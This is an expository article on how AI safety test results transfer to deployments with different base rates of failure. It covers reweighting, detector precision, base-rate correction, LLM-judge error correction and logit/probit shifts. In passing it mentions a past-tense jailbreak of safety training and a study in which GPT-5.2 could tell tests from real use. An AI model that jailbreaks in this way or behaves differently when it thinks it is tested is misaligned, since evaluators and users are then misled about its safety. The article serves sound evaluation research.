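# How evaluation results transfer between settings with different base rates of failure

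## Base rates of failure and the ways to measure a safeguard's effect

Developers usually test an AI system before release by counting how often it fails on a set of cases. People then use this count to predict how the system will behave after release. The prediction requires an extra assumption, because testers tend to pick cases that are likely to provoke a failure, and such cases are rare in ordinary use. Medical statisticians face the same problem when they apply the results of a drug trial in very sick patients to healthier ones, and many of the methods in this area come from them.

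The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with guidance from over 100 experts, uses the name "evaluation gap" for the finding that test results before deployment do not reliably predict usefulness or risk afterwards. One reason is that many benchmarks (standard test sets with a score) do not measure the ability they are supposed to measure. Testers also cannot foresee every way in which a system will fail. For example, researchers have got past safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense. In one study that the report cites, language models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. A general benchmark may therefore miss failures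 that users later meet, although a test built to provoke failures will normally show far more of them than users meet.

Developers warn against using tests designed to provoke failures to predict how often failures will occur in ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the company's flagship model, describes tests that OpenAI built around real conversations its existing models did not yet handle well. OpenAI warns that error rates on these tests are "not representative of average production traffic". It gave a similar warning about its tests of Anthropic's Claude 4 models, which it ran in environments "specifically designed to be difficult".

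OpenAI has also published both numbers for an earlier model, GPT-5.4. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares the model's failure rate on "challenging prompts" (real prompts that had previously led a model to misbehave) with its failure rate in ChatGPT after release. Six of the paper's nine categories of disallowed content follow, with the ratio between the two rates calculated from its figures.

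| Category | Failures on challenging prompts | Failures per 100,000 replies in use | Test rate divided by rate in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 61 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 331 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | 146 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | 1,234 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | – |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 | 351 |

The test rates are higher, as expected, but no single factor converts them into rates in use, because the ratio ranges from 61 to 1,234. The ranking of categories also changes. The failure rate for violence is more than twice that for sexual content in the test, but about an eighth of it in use. The test found no failures for non-violent wrongdoing, yet such failures occurred in 11.4 of every 100,000 replies in use.

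Benchmark builders rarely account for differences in base rates. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% use the share of tests passed or failed as their main or only result. They object that benchmark builders often present these shares as probabilities of unsafe behaviour, although some of the requests tested are orders of magnitude more common than others. In WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, they estimate that 0.05% of queries involve self-harm and 5.93% involve sexual content.

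### Settings and base rates

A *setting* is a test or a deployment with its own inputs, users and conditions. A staged attack on a coding agent is one setting, and the same agent working on a company's code is another. Deployments need to be described as carefully as tests. The "use" in the table above means ChatGPT conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excludes business accounts, traffic from outside developers' software, and conversations with file attachments. A company that builds its own product on GPT-5.4 has a different setting and may have quite different rates.

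The *base rate of failure* is the share of a setting's cases in which the failure of interest occurs, such as the 63.4 harassing replies per 100,000. It depends partly on decisions that have nothing to do with the system.

A measured failure rate depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) drew 9,000 replies per model from 90 prompts and scored them under three definitions: harmful replies only, harmful replies plus failures to refuse, and both of those plus gibberish. The model GPT-OSS produced gibberish 6.10% of the time. Gemma produced almost none, but failed to refuse 14.14% of the time. Each model therefore looks better or worse depending on the definition. The paper then multiplies the failure rate by the number of queries to get the expected number of incidents, which at 14.14% and a million queries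 would be 141,400. This forecast holds only if the million queries resemble the 90 prompts.

A failure rate also depends on its denominator. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of self-driving cars. American regulators collect crash reports, but a fleet that drives more miles has more chances to crash, so the number of crashes is a poor measure of risk unless it is divided by the miles driven. Even then, the rate is specific to the roads, weather and places where the cars drove. For AI systems, the denominator may be a reply, a conversation, a task or a user, and the rate per conversation will be higher than the rate per reply whenever conversations contain several replies.

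The choice of cases also affects the failure rate. *ShellBench* (2026) is a benchmark of everyday tasks for AI agents, systems that act through tools such as a computer's command line. Across its 53,100 runs, 15.7% fail a safety criterion, with rates ranging from 9.4% for GPT-6 Astra to 24.4% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Some of its tasks have no safety criteria, and runs on those tasks count as passes. Adding more of them would lower every model's failure rate without making any model safer.

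*Baseline risk* is the failure rate in a setting without the safeguard under study. A *safeguard* is any measure meant to reduce failures, such as a filter on inputs, a critic model that reviews another model's work, or extra safety training. If a chatbot gives harmful answers to 2% of requests when its filter is off, its baseline risk with respect to the filter is 2%. It is easy to confuse baseline risk with the failure rate a company observes in its live product, which normally already includes the effect of its safeguards. OpenAI ran the Astra tests on harmful requests without system-level safeguards, while the live product has classifiers and other protections around the model. Measuring the effect of those protections in use requires the failure rate that would occur without them, which nobody observes directly while they are switched on.

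### Mix shift and conditional shift

A failure rate can differ between two settings for two reasons. *Mix shift* is a change in how common each kind of case is, while behaviour within each kind stays the same. For example, a chatbot might receive fewer requests for weapons advice in use than in a test, but answer each one as it would have in the test. *Conditional shift* is a change in behaviour within a kind of case. For example, the chatbot might refuse the same request for weapons advice more often in the test than in use.

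Machine-learning researchers usually call mix shift "covariate shift". *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) defines it as a change in the inputs while the probability of each label, given the input, stays the same.

In a hypothetical test, half the requests are hostile and half are ordinary. A chatbot fails on 20% of the hostile requests and 0.2% of the ordinary ones, so its overall failure rate is 10.1%. In deployment, only 1% of requests are hostile. If the chatbot's failure rate on each kind of request stays the same, mix shift alone lowers the overall rate to 0.398%. If real attackers are more skilled than the testers, so that the chatbot fails on 40% of hostile requests, the deployment rate is 0.598% instead. This conditional shift adds only 0.2 percentage points, compared with the 9.7-point drop from mix shift, but users encounter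 about 50% more failures than the 0.398% forecast implied.

The apparent size of the conditional shift depends on which inputs one averages over. The same doubling on hostile requests adds 10 points on the test's mix and 0.2 on the deployment's. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) handles this with an intermediate set of inputs. It moves from the old inputs to the intermediate ones, compares the old and new behaviour there, then moves to the new inputs. The changes from these three steps add up exactly to the total change. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) extends the split to subgroups, because an average can hide a group for which performance changed a lot.

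Whether a change counts as a mix shift or a conditional shift also depends partly on how finely the analyst sorts the cases. If attackers are more skilled in deployment, an analyst who puts all hostile requests in one category will find a conditional shift, while one who separates crude attacks from skilled ones may find only a mix shift, with stable failure rates inside each category. Any claim that behaviour "within each kind" carries over therefore applies to a particular way of sorting the cases.

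Sorting requests into finer categories does not help if a model reacts to the test itself. Williams and colleagues gave separate copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 full records of that model's work and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real traffic. The copies classed 98.9% to 100% of the records from conventional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. A model that can tell tests from real use could behave differently in each, so it could fail on the same request at different rates. The experiment shows that GPT-5.2 can make this distinction but does not establish that its behaviour changes. The judgements also seem to have rested mostly on obvious cues in the format, such as exam-style questions. Explicit reasoning about being tested was rarer, but it too was more common in tests, appearing in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from two groups of alignment tests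 and in 0.018% of real traffic.

### A failure rate, a detector's performance and a safeguard's benefit

People who ask whether a result "transfers" may mean different quantities. One is a model's failure rate, the subject so far. Another is the performance of a detector, a tool that flags cases it classifies as failures or attacks. A third is the benefit of a safeguard, which compares the failure rates with and without it in the same setting.

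Measuring a detector's performance takes at least two numbers. The *detection rate* is the share of true failures or attacks that it flags (called sensitivity in medicine), and the *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags (one minus specificity). If a test contains 100 hijacked agent sessions and 1,000 harmless ones, and the detector flags 80 of the hijacked and 50 of the harmless, the detection rate is 80% and the false-positive rate is 5%. Both rates depend on the threshold, the score above which the detector raises a flag. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless cases.

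*Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are true failures or attacks. In this example it is 80 out of 130, or 62%. Precision depends on how common attacks are as well as on the detector, because more harmless sessions produce more false alarms at the same false-positive rate. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations of such detectors. Where test sets mixed both classes, attacks or other anomalies made up between 16.5% and 86.3% of the samples, and no evaluation varied the share. Hijacks probably make up a small share of sessions in real use, though nobody knows how small. The researchers calculated that one of their own detectors would have a precision of 7.6% at an attack share of 2%, or about twelve false alerts for every true one.

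A detector becomes a safeguard only when a flag leads to an action that changes the outcome, such as blocking a reply. Its benefit then depends on the action as well as the detection, and on how often the action spoils a case that would have gone well. Abbasi and colleagues studied audits of finished sessions, where an alert goes to a human analyst after the agent has acted, so their detection rate measures hijacks found rather than harm prevented.

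### Four measures of the same benefit

Suppose testers run the same set of cases once with a safeguard off and once with it on. Without the safeguard, 40% of the cases fail, and with it, 10% fail. At least four commonly used measures summarise that result.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | 10% − 40% | −30 percentage points |
| Risk ratio | 10% / 40% | 0.25 |
| Odds ratio | (0.10/0.90) / (0.40/0.60) | 0.167 |
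| Success ratio | 90% / 60% | 1.5 |

Suppose a safeguard reduces failures from 400 to 100 per 1,000 cases. The *risk difference* is the failure rate with the safeguard minus the rate without it, or 300 fewer failures per 1,000 cases. The *risk ratio* is the failure rate with the safeguard divided by the rate without it. Here it is 0.25, a 75% reduction in failures. The *success ratio*, known in medicine as the survival ratio, is the success rate with the safeguard divided by the rate without it. Here it is 1.5, because successes rise from 600 to 900 per 1,000 cases.

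The *odds ratio* needs a little more explanation. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen,

$$\text{odds} = \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A failure rate of 40% means odds of 0.4/0.6, or 0.667, which is two failures for every three successes. A failure rate of 10% means odds of 0.1/0.9, or 0.111, which is one failure for every nine successes. The odds ratio is 0.111/0.667, or one sixth. Odds and probabilities are nearly equal for rare events (a probability of 1% is odds of 0.0101), so the odds ratio is close to the risk ratio when failures are rare both with and without the safeguard. At 40% the two differ substantially, and reading an odds ratio of 0.167 as "failures fall by five sixths" overstates the benefit, since a drop from 40% to 10% is a fall of three quarters.

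Statisticians often take the natural logarithm of the odds, called the *log-odds*. Unlike probabilities, log-odds have no upper or lower limit, and they are zero when the probability is 50%. Adding any amount to a log-odds therefore gives a value that converts back into a valid probability, whereas adding 30 percentage points to a failure rate of 90% gives an impossible 120%. In the example, the log-odds of failure go from −0.405 to −2.197. The difference, −1.792, is the logarithm of the odds ratio, one sixth, so a constant odds ratio is equivalent to a constant step on the log-odds scale.

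Counting successes instead of failures reverses the sign of the risk difference and inverts the odds ratio, here from 1/6 to 6. The risk ratio changes from 1/4 to 1.5, rather than to its reciprocal, 4, so the failure and success ratios describe different aspects of the safeguard's effect. These two ratios differ more when failures are already rare. OpenAI reports that the share of hidden malicious instructions its models resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with GPT-6 Astra. The success rate rose by a factor of only 1.04, while the failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, about an eighteenth of what it was.

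All four measures describe the running example correctly. But if the baseline risk changes from 40%, at most one of them can keep the same value, unless the safeguard has no effect.

### Six views and two empirical questions

Writers on the subject differ over what, if anything, one may carry from a test to a deployment with another base rate:

- Failure rates within each kind of input carry over, so one needs only to weight them by how common each kind is in the new setting.
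- The result shifts by a constant amount on a suitable scale, for instance the same risk ratio or the same step in log-odds.
- No single test is enough, but results from several settings can be pooled into an average, with a range for the next setting that reflects *heterogeneity*, the real variation between settings beyond sampling noise.
- A safeguard's benefit changes with baseline risk in a way that one has to estimate, by fitting a regression across many settings.
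- The benefit is a balance of two rates that one must count separately: the *recovery rate*, the share of failing cases that the safeguard turns into successes, and the *disruption rate*, the share of successful cases that it turns into failures.
- Only cases sampled from deployment itself give a trustworthy rate, for example through *deployment simulation*, in which a new model answers real past conversations before its release.

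Some of these methods can be combined, and a few would give nearly the same answer in easy cases. They differ mostly on two questions of fact. One is whether a detector that catches 80% of failures where failures are common still catches 80% where they are rare. The other is whether a safeguard that removes three quarters of failures at a baseline risk of 40% also removes three quarters at 4% or 0.4%.

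## The view that failure rates within each kind of input carry over

A chatbot has no obvious reason to handle a request for weapons advice differently just because such requests are rare. If it fails on 10% of them in a test, it may well fail on 10% of them in deployment, even if they make up 40% of the test and a tiny fraction of real traffic. People who hold this view expect mix shift but no conditional shift. They forecast the overall failure rate in deployment as

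$$F = \sum_k s_k f_k,$$

where $f_k$ is the failure rate on requests of kind $k$ in the test and $s_k$ is the share of deployment requests of that kind. Statisticians call this calculation standardisation, and demographers use it to compare death rates between countries with different age structures.

This view is attractive mainly because it reduces the work of evaluation. Testers can include thousands of rare, dangerous requests and measure the failure rate on each kind precisely, without waiting for users to send them. They then only need to measure what share of users' requests each kind makes up. A company with a different product can reuse the failure rates and combine them with its own shares.

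In a hypothetical test, a model fails on 10% of all requests. The table splits the test into three categories of harm and applies the formula to a deployment where all three are rare.

| Kind of request | Share of test | Failure rate in test | Share of deployment | Expected failures per 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons advice | 40% | 10% | 0.01% | 1 |
| Self-harm | 40% | 5% | 0.1% | 5 |
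| Harassment | 20% | 20% | 1% | 200 |

The forecast is 206 failures per 100,000 requests, or about 0.2%. Weapons advice accounts for 40% of the failures in the test but less than 0.5% of those in deployment.

The other 98.89% of deployment requests fall into none of these categories, and the forecast counts no failures on them. If the model fails on 0.1% of them, that adds about 99 failures per 100,000 requests. A test made up only of harmful requests can't measure the failure rate on these other requests.

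### Weighting a real benchmark

Yu and colleagues apply the formula to published results from AIR 2024, a benchmark of harmful requests. They count every reply that is not a refusal as a failure and multiply the failure rate in each category by that category's share of queries in WildChat. These are their results for Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024.

| Category | Failure rate on the benchmark | Share of WildChat queries | Weighted failures per 100,000 queries |
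|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 19.4% | 5.93% | 1,150 |
| Violence and extremism | 15.2% | 0.79% | 120 |
| Hate and toxicity | 4.9% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 0.05% | 1 |

On the benchmark, sexual content and violence look like problems of similar size, but after weighting, sexual content produces almost ten times as many failures as violence. Weighting also widens the gap between the top and bottom rows from about ninefold to about a thousandfold.

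Yu and colleagues' claim that the weighting preserves the ranking of models holds within a category, because the weighting multiplies every model's failure rate by the same share, but it does not necessarily hold for the total. With the four categories weighted equally, Claude 3 Opus fails on 14.9% of requests and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 fails on 17.1%. With WildChat's shares, Opus has about 2,000 failures per 100,000 queries across the four categories and Llama has 1,370. The order reverses because Opus refuses fewer of the sexual requests, which dominate the total.

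The potential harm from a model depends on its number of users as well as the mix of requests. In a second example, Yu and colleagues tested how chatbots respond to American teenagers in mental-health crises. In scenarios involving a suicide attempt, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both fell below the researchers' standard in 12.5% of cases. The researchers still estimated that the burden of potential harm was about 14 times higher for GPT-5.6 Sol, largely because they put ChatGPT's share of these users at 59% and Claude's at 3%. They describe the estimate as an illustration because it relies on an assumed number of conversations per user.

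WildChat's shares also allow a rough check of the view against the GPT-5.4 results that Williams and colleagues published. Multiplying GPT-5.4's failure rate on OpenAI's challenging prompts by the WildChat share gives a forecast for each of four categories.

| Category | Forecast failures per 100,000 | Failures per 100,000 replies in use |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 397 | 110.2 |
| Violence | 134 | 13.7 |
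| Hate | 8.0 | 39.0 |
| Self-harm | 0.65 | 3.7 |

All four forecasts are within a factor of ten of the real rate, while the unweighted test rates were too high by factors of 61 to 1,234. Weighting also correctly moves sexual content above violence. But two forecasts are too high and two are too low, so multiplying them all by the same constant would not fix the remaining errors.

The shares may be wrong, since WildChat's users differ from ChatGPT's and the two sources may define the categories differently. The failure rates may also be wrong, because OpenAI chose the challenging prompts for having already led a model to misbehave. A violent request in the test is therefore probably harder to handle than a typical one in use, which would make the forecasts too high. Forecasts can also be too low, because some failures start from requests outside the category. Yu and colleagues cite research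 in which some benign prompts drew harmful replies. The research they cite also found that prompts labelled "violent wrongdoing" fell into distinct groups, such as operational planning and role-play, so a category's failure rate may change with the mix of prompts in it.

Weighting cannot help where a test records no failures, as with GPT-5.4 and non-violent wrongdoing. The formula then predicts no failures in deployment, whatever the share of each kind of input.

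### Precision and Bayes' rule

The same reasoning applies to detectors if one sorts cases by whether they are actually attacks or harmless sessions. The detection rate $d$ and the false-positive rate $f$ then carry over. Precision does not carry over, but one can calculate it from $d$ and $f$ for any base rate.

Let $\pi$ be the share of sessions that are attacks. Attacks that the detector flags make up $\pi d$ of all sessions, and harmless sessions that it flags make up $(1-\pi)f$. Precision is the first quantity divided by the sum of both, which is Bayes' rule:

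$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}.$$

For a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate, 100,000 sessions would give these results:

| Share of attacks | Attacks flagged | Harmless sessions flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45,000 | 500 | 98.9% |
| 1% | 900 | 990 | 47.6% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |

The middle row is an example about detectors of AI-generated images from *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, by Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026). They conclude that accuracy on a test with equal numbers of real and synthetic items is a poor guide to performance in deployment.

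When attacks are rare, the false-positive rate affects precision much more than the detection rate does. At one attack per thousand sessions, raising the detection rate from 90% to 100% would lift precision only from 8.3% to 9.1%. Cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would lift precision to 47.4%.

Sorting cases by what they really are involves a different assumption from sorting them by their visible content. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) illustrate the difference with a pneumonia epidemic in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*. The disease becomes more common but its symptoms stay the same, which they call "label shift". A patient with a cough is then more likely to have pneumonia than before, so anyone who assumed that a fixed share of coughing patients have pneumonia would underestimate the epidemic. Under covariate shift, by contrast, the probability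 of disease given the symptoms stays fixed.

Both assumptions can hold at once only in special cases, so an analyst usually has to choose between them. Lipton and colleagues link the choice to which way causation runs. Diseases cause symptoms, so label shift suits diagnosis. By the same logic, it suits attack detection, because an attack causes the traces a detector picks up. But a request helps cause a chatbot's failure, so for chatbots it is more natural to assume a fixed failure rate for each kind of request.

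### Adjusting a classifier to a new base rate

Many classifiers output a probability instead of a yes or no, and this probability depends on how common attacks were in the training data. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, explain how to correct it without retraining. Suppose half the sessions in a detector's training data were attacks, and the detector gives a new session a 90% probability of being one. In deployment, only 2% of sessions are attacks. The correction has three steps:

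1. Multiply the probability of an attack by the new share of attacks over the old share: 0.9 × 0.02/0.5 = 0.036.
2. Do the same for the probability that the session is harmless: 0.1 × 0.98/0.5 = 0.196.
3. Divide the first result by the sum of the two: 0.036/0.232 = 0.155.

The corrected probability is 15.5%. The correction assumes that attacks look the same in both settings, that harmless sessions do too, and that only the shares of each differ. It doesn't change how the detector ranks sessions, so the detector gets no better at telling attacks from harmless sessions. It does change the sensible threshold, because the detector would have to output 98% before an attack was as likely as not.

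This correction requires the new base rate, which is usually unknown. Two common methods estimate it from unlabelled deployment data.

The simpler one starts from the share of sessions that the detector flags, $q$. This share consists of true and false alarms, so $q = \pi d + (1-\pi) f$. Solving for the share of attacks gives

$$\pi = \frac{q - f}{d - f}.$$

If the detector with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate flags 1.89% of sessions, the estimated share of attacks is (1.89% − 1%) / (90% − 1%), or 1%. Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen formula, from *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is.

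Lipton and colleagues extend the method to any number of classes and prove that the estimate approaches the true value as the data grow, under three conditions. Cases within each class must look the same in both settings. Every class in deployment must also appear in the labelled data. The classifier must be able to tell the classes apart, because otherwise $d$ equals $f$ and the formula divides by zero.

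The formula also helps measure the shares in the standardisation formula, because developers often use a classifier to sort deployment requests into kinds. If 0.01% of requests concern weapons and the classifier has a 1% false-positive rate, it will put about 1% of requests in that category. An uncorrected forecast of weapons failures would then be about a hundred times too high.

Saerens and colleagues proposed another method, which uses the classifier's probabilities directly. It takes the base rate in the training data as its first estimate, corrects each session's probability to match that estimate, and averages the corrected probabilities to get a new estimate. It repeats this until the estimate stops changing. For example, suppose a detector trained on equal numbers of attacks and harmless sessions gives 180 of 1,000 deployment sessions a 90% probability of being attacks and the other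 820 a 10% probability. The estimate goes from 50% to 24.4%, then 16.2%, then 13.2%, and settles at 10%.

They tested both methods on artificial data, with a neural network trained on two equally common classes. When the true share of one class was 10%, their method estimated it at 14.7% on average and the flag-based method at 18.1%. Their method still raised accuracy from 90.1% without any correction to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% that the network reached when they gave it the true share.

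These errors are large for such a favourable case. The researchers changed only the shares, so the assumption of label shift held by construction, yet both estimates were too close to the 50% in the training data. The flag-based method probably did worse partly because the researchers estimated the network's error rates on its own training data, where a network usually makes fewer mistakes. An error of 4.7 percentage points would also be 47 times as large as a base rate of one in a thousand, and the lowest share they tried in this experiment was one in ten.

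### Removing a judge's errors from a failure rate

Developers often use a language model as a judge to decide which replies are failures, because human reviewers are slow and expensive. The judge's mistakes affect the measured failure rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the Rogan–Gladen formula to correct for them. People label a calibration sample, and the developer compares the judge's decisions with these labels to estimate the judge's detection and false-positive rates. The developer then uses these rates in the formula to correct the measured failure rate.

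In their example, a judge accepts 30% of incorrect answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. If an incorrect answer counts as a failure, the judge has a detection rate of 70% and a false-positive rate of 10%. The judge overcounts failures when the true failure rate is below 25% and undercounts them when the rate is above 25%.

The judge's errors can greatly distort comparisons between settings with different base rates. Suppose a model fails 60% of the time in a hard test and 1% of the time in deployment. The judge would measure a failure rate of 46% in the test and 10.6% in deployment. The true rate falls by a factor of 60, but the measured rate falls by a factor of only about 4. The formula recovers both true rates: (46 − 10)/60 = 60%, and (10.6 − 10)/60 = 1%.

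The second correction is fragile because it subtracts two nearly equal numbers. If the calibration sample contains 1,000 correct answers, the estimated false-positive rate has a standard error of about 0.95 percentage points. Dividing by 0.6 gives an error of about 1.6 points in the corrected rate, which is larger than the 1% rate being measured. Reducing that error to 0.1 points would take about 245,000 human-labeled correct answers. For a judge that has the same error rates and accepts 30% of answers, Lee and colleagues calculate that about 200 labels give an interval 10 points wide. That interval may be narrow enough for a hard test, but it is too wide to be useful for a deployment where failures are rare.

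Researchers who applied the formula in 2026 ran into these limits:

- *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) examined whether language models recommend items that are missing from a catalogue. For the film catalogue MovieLens, the human labels included only three items from outside the catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero.
- *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a classifier to decide whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. Its false-positive rate was 3.2%, so the researchers set the corrected share to zero whenever the classifier marked fewer than 3.2% of pairs as similar.
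- *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) compared two arms of an experiment. The correction shrank the difference between them from 11.3 to 3.2 percentage points, with an interval that included zero.
- *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge that caught only about a fifth of failure patterns in working transaction agents. The correction suggested that the true failure rate was three to six times the measured one, but the paper treats this as a rough illustration, because nobody had measured the judge's false-positive rate. Where the judge flagged nothing, the formula could not give a useful estimate.

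More labels would help with most of these problems, but they would not help if the judge's error rates differ between the calibration sample and the new setting. Lee and colleagues show that their method remains unbiased when the two contain different shares of correct answers, while some rival methods become biased. This result requires the judge's decisions to depend only on whether an answer is correct, not, for example, on which model wrote it.

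Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a case where this requirement fails badly. He scored judges by their detection rate minus their false-positive rate, which gives 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 on answers from the model Qwen 2.5 and only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3. Correcting the results for both models with one model's calibration put the wrong model ahead with confidence. In one set of Fiedler's simulations, sharing a calibration across models for which the judge's scores differed by 0.3 gave worse results than no correction.

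### A test with both kinds of shift

*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares what happens when only the mix of inputs changes with what happens when behaviour changes. The researchers studied classifiers that sort users' requests by intent, answering when their confidence is high enough and otherwise abstaining. Some requests were out of scope because they matched none of the available intents. Precision is the share of answered requests that the classifier gets right, and *coverage* is the share of all requests that it answers. The researchers chose confidence thresholds that a statistical test could certify as reaching 90% precision.

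They first changed only the mix, by raising the share of out-of-scope requests to 30%. With the old thresholds, precision fell to 75.3%. Reweighting the calibration data with the true shares brought it back to 93.5%, but the classifiers then answered only 45.5% of requests. When they had to estimate the shares, coverage was higher, at 68.7%, but precision was 86.7%, below the target.

They then left the requests unchanged and turned some of the classifiers' confident correct answers into errors. When they changed 5% of these answers, recalibrating on newly labelled data gave 91.3% precision at 51.7% coverage. At 10%, no threshold passed the test in any repetition, so the classifiers abstained on everything.

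The first experiment supports the view's arithmetic. It cannot show that behaviour within each kind of input is stable in practice, because the researchers built that stability into the experiment. The estimated shares of each kind were not good enough to meet the target, which shows that measuring them is harder than it sounds.

Priye and colleagues also calculated how much data a developer needs to certify several groups separately. If the true error rate is 5% and the target is at most 10%, the developer needs 179 labelled examples that the classifier answers to have an 80% chance of certifying a single group. With fifty groups, each needs 450, or 22,500 in total. If the true error rate is 9%, each of the fifty needs 13,407. Sorting requests into finer kinds may make failure rates more stable, but every new kind needs its own labelled sample.

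### Why unlabelled inputs cannot reveal a change in behaviour

Reweighting relies on differences in how common each input is in the two settings. In the second experiment, the requests were the same before and after the change, so there were no differences to use. A more sophisticated method would not help if it used only the requests, because they are the same whether a classifier answers all of them correctly or gets 5% of them wrong. Records of the classifier's answers help only if someone checks whether the answers are right. Lipton and colleagues point out more generally that correcting for a shift without new labels requires an assumption about what stayed the same.

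A change in the number of flags can also have more than one explanation. The detector's 1.89% flag rate meant that 1% of sessions were attacks only if its detection rate was still 90% and its false-positive rate still 1%. If attackers had become harder to catch and the detection rate had dropped to 50%, the same flag rate would mean that 1.8% of sessions were attacks. If the false-positive rate had instead risen to 1.89%, there might be no attacks at all.

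Labels from deployment can distinguish these cases, but detecting small changes requires many labels. Priye and colleagues simulated a monitor that labelled 5% of traffic. It detected a 2.5% change in behaviour within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time.

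## The view that results shift by a constant amount on a suitable scale

Reweighting requires a failure rate for every kind of input and an estimate of how common each kind is in deployment, but many developers have only one overall score per test. They could still forecast a deployment result if moving from the test to deployment changed every model's score by the same amount. They would measure the change on last year's model and apply it to this year's. People reason similarly about safeguards when they expect a filter that removes three quarters of failures in a test to remove three quarters everywhere.

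Saying that results shift by a constant amount means little unless the scale is specified. Two failure rates can keep the same difference, ratio or distance in log-odds across settings, and the resulting forecasts may differ severalfold.

### Logit and probit scales

Suppose one model fails on 50% of the cases in a test and a better model fails on 26.9%, a gap of 23.1 percentage points. In a deployment where the weaker model fails on only 5% of cases, the same gap would give the better model a failure rate of −18.1%. Large gaps in percentage points therefore have to shrink as failure rates approach 0% or 100%.

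Log-odds, unlike failure rates, have no upper or lower limit. Statisticians use *logit* to mean both the function that turns a probability into log-odds and the unit of log-odds. A failure rate of 50% is 0 on this scale and 26.9% is −1, so the two models are one logit apart. If they stay one logit apart in a setting where the weaker model fails 5% of the time, the better one fails 1.9% of the time, a gap of 3.1 percentage points.

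The *probit* scale serves the same purpose but uses the standard normal distribution, or bell curve. The probit of a probability $p$, written $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, is the point with a fraction $p$ of the area under the curve to its left. A probability of 50% has a probit of 0, 15.9% has a probit of −1, and 2.3% has a probit of −2.

The table applies a constant step on each scale. The step is one logit or 0.616 probits, both of which turn 50% into 26.9%.

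| Weaker model's failure rate | Better model's rate, constant logit step | Better model's rate, constant probit step |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 26.9% | 26.9% |
| 5% | 1.9% | 1.2% |
| 0.1% | 0.037% | 0.011% |

For failure rates between about 10% and 90%, the two scales are almost proportional, so results from a hard test provide little evidence about which one is right. When failures are rare, forecasts based on the two scales differ by a factor of more than three. A developer who extrapolates from a test with many failures to a deployment with very few therefore relies on a choice of scale that is hard to check against the test data.

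### Item response theory

Psychometricians, who study the measurement of abilities, developed *item response theory* to compare people who had answered different exam questions. It gives one reason to expect constant steps. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, each test-taker has an ability $\theta$, each question has a difficulty $b$, and the chance of success depends only on the difference:

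$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}.$$

The log-odds of success are then $\theta - b$. A model with ability $\theta = 2$ succeeds on 88.1% of tasks with difficulty $b = 0$ and 26.9% of tasks with difficulty $b = 3$. A model with ability 1 succeeds on 73.1% and 11.9%. The gap between the two models is exactly one logit for tasks of any difficulty. It is also about 15 percentage points at both difficulties here, but that is a coincidence of these numbers.

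More flexible versions of the theory allow success to depend more steeply on ability for some tasks than for others. The gap between two models then varies from task to task, even in logits. A constant shift is therefore realistic only if success on the tasks in both settings depends on the same ability, and equally steeply.

### The straight line between scores on two tests

Image classification provided the best-known evidence for this view. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard collections of labelled photographs. They drew images from the original sources and closely followed the original labelling process. Classifiers still did worse on the new images, with accuracy falling by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But the ranking of classifiers barely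 changed, and the old scores predicted the new ones well. On CIFAR-10 the relation was roughly

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.69 \times \text{original accuracy} - 72.7\%.$$

The line fits well within the classifiers' range of original accuracies, 83% to 98%, but it would predict an accuracy of −5.1% for a classifier with an original accuracy of 40%. Recht and colleagues found that a line on the probit scale fitted better.

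Their figures for individual classifiers show how close this line is to a constant shift. The table gives four of their CIFAR-10 results as failure rates, with the size of each increase.
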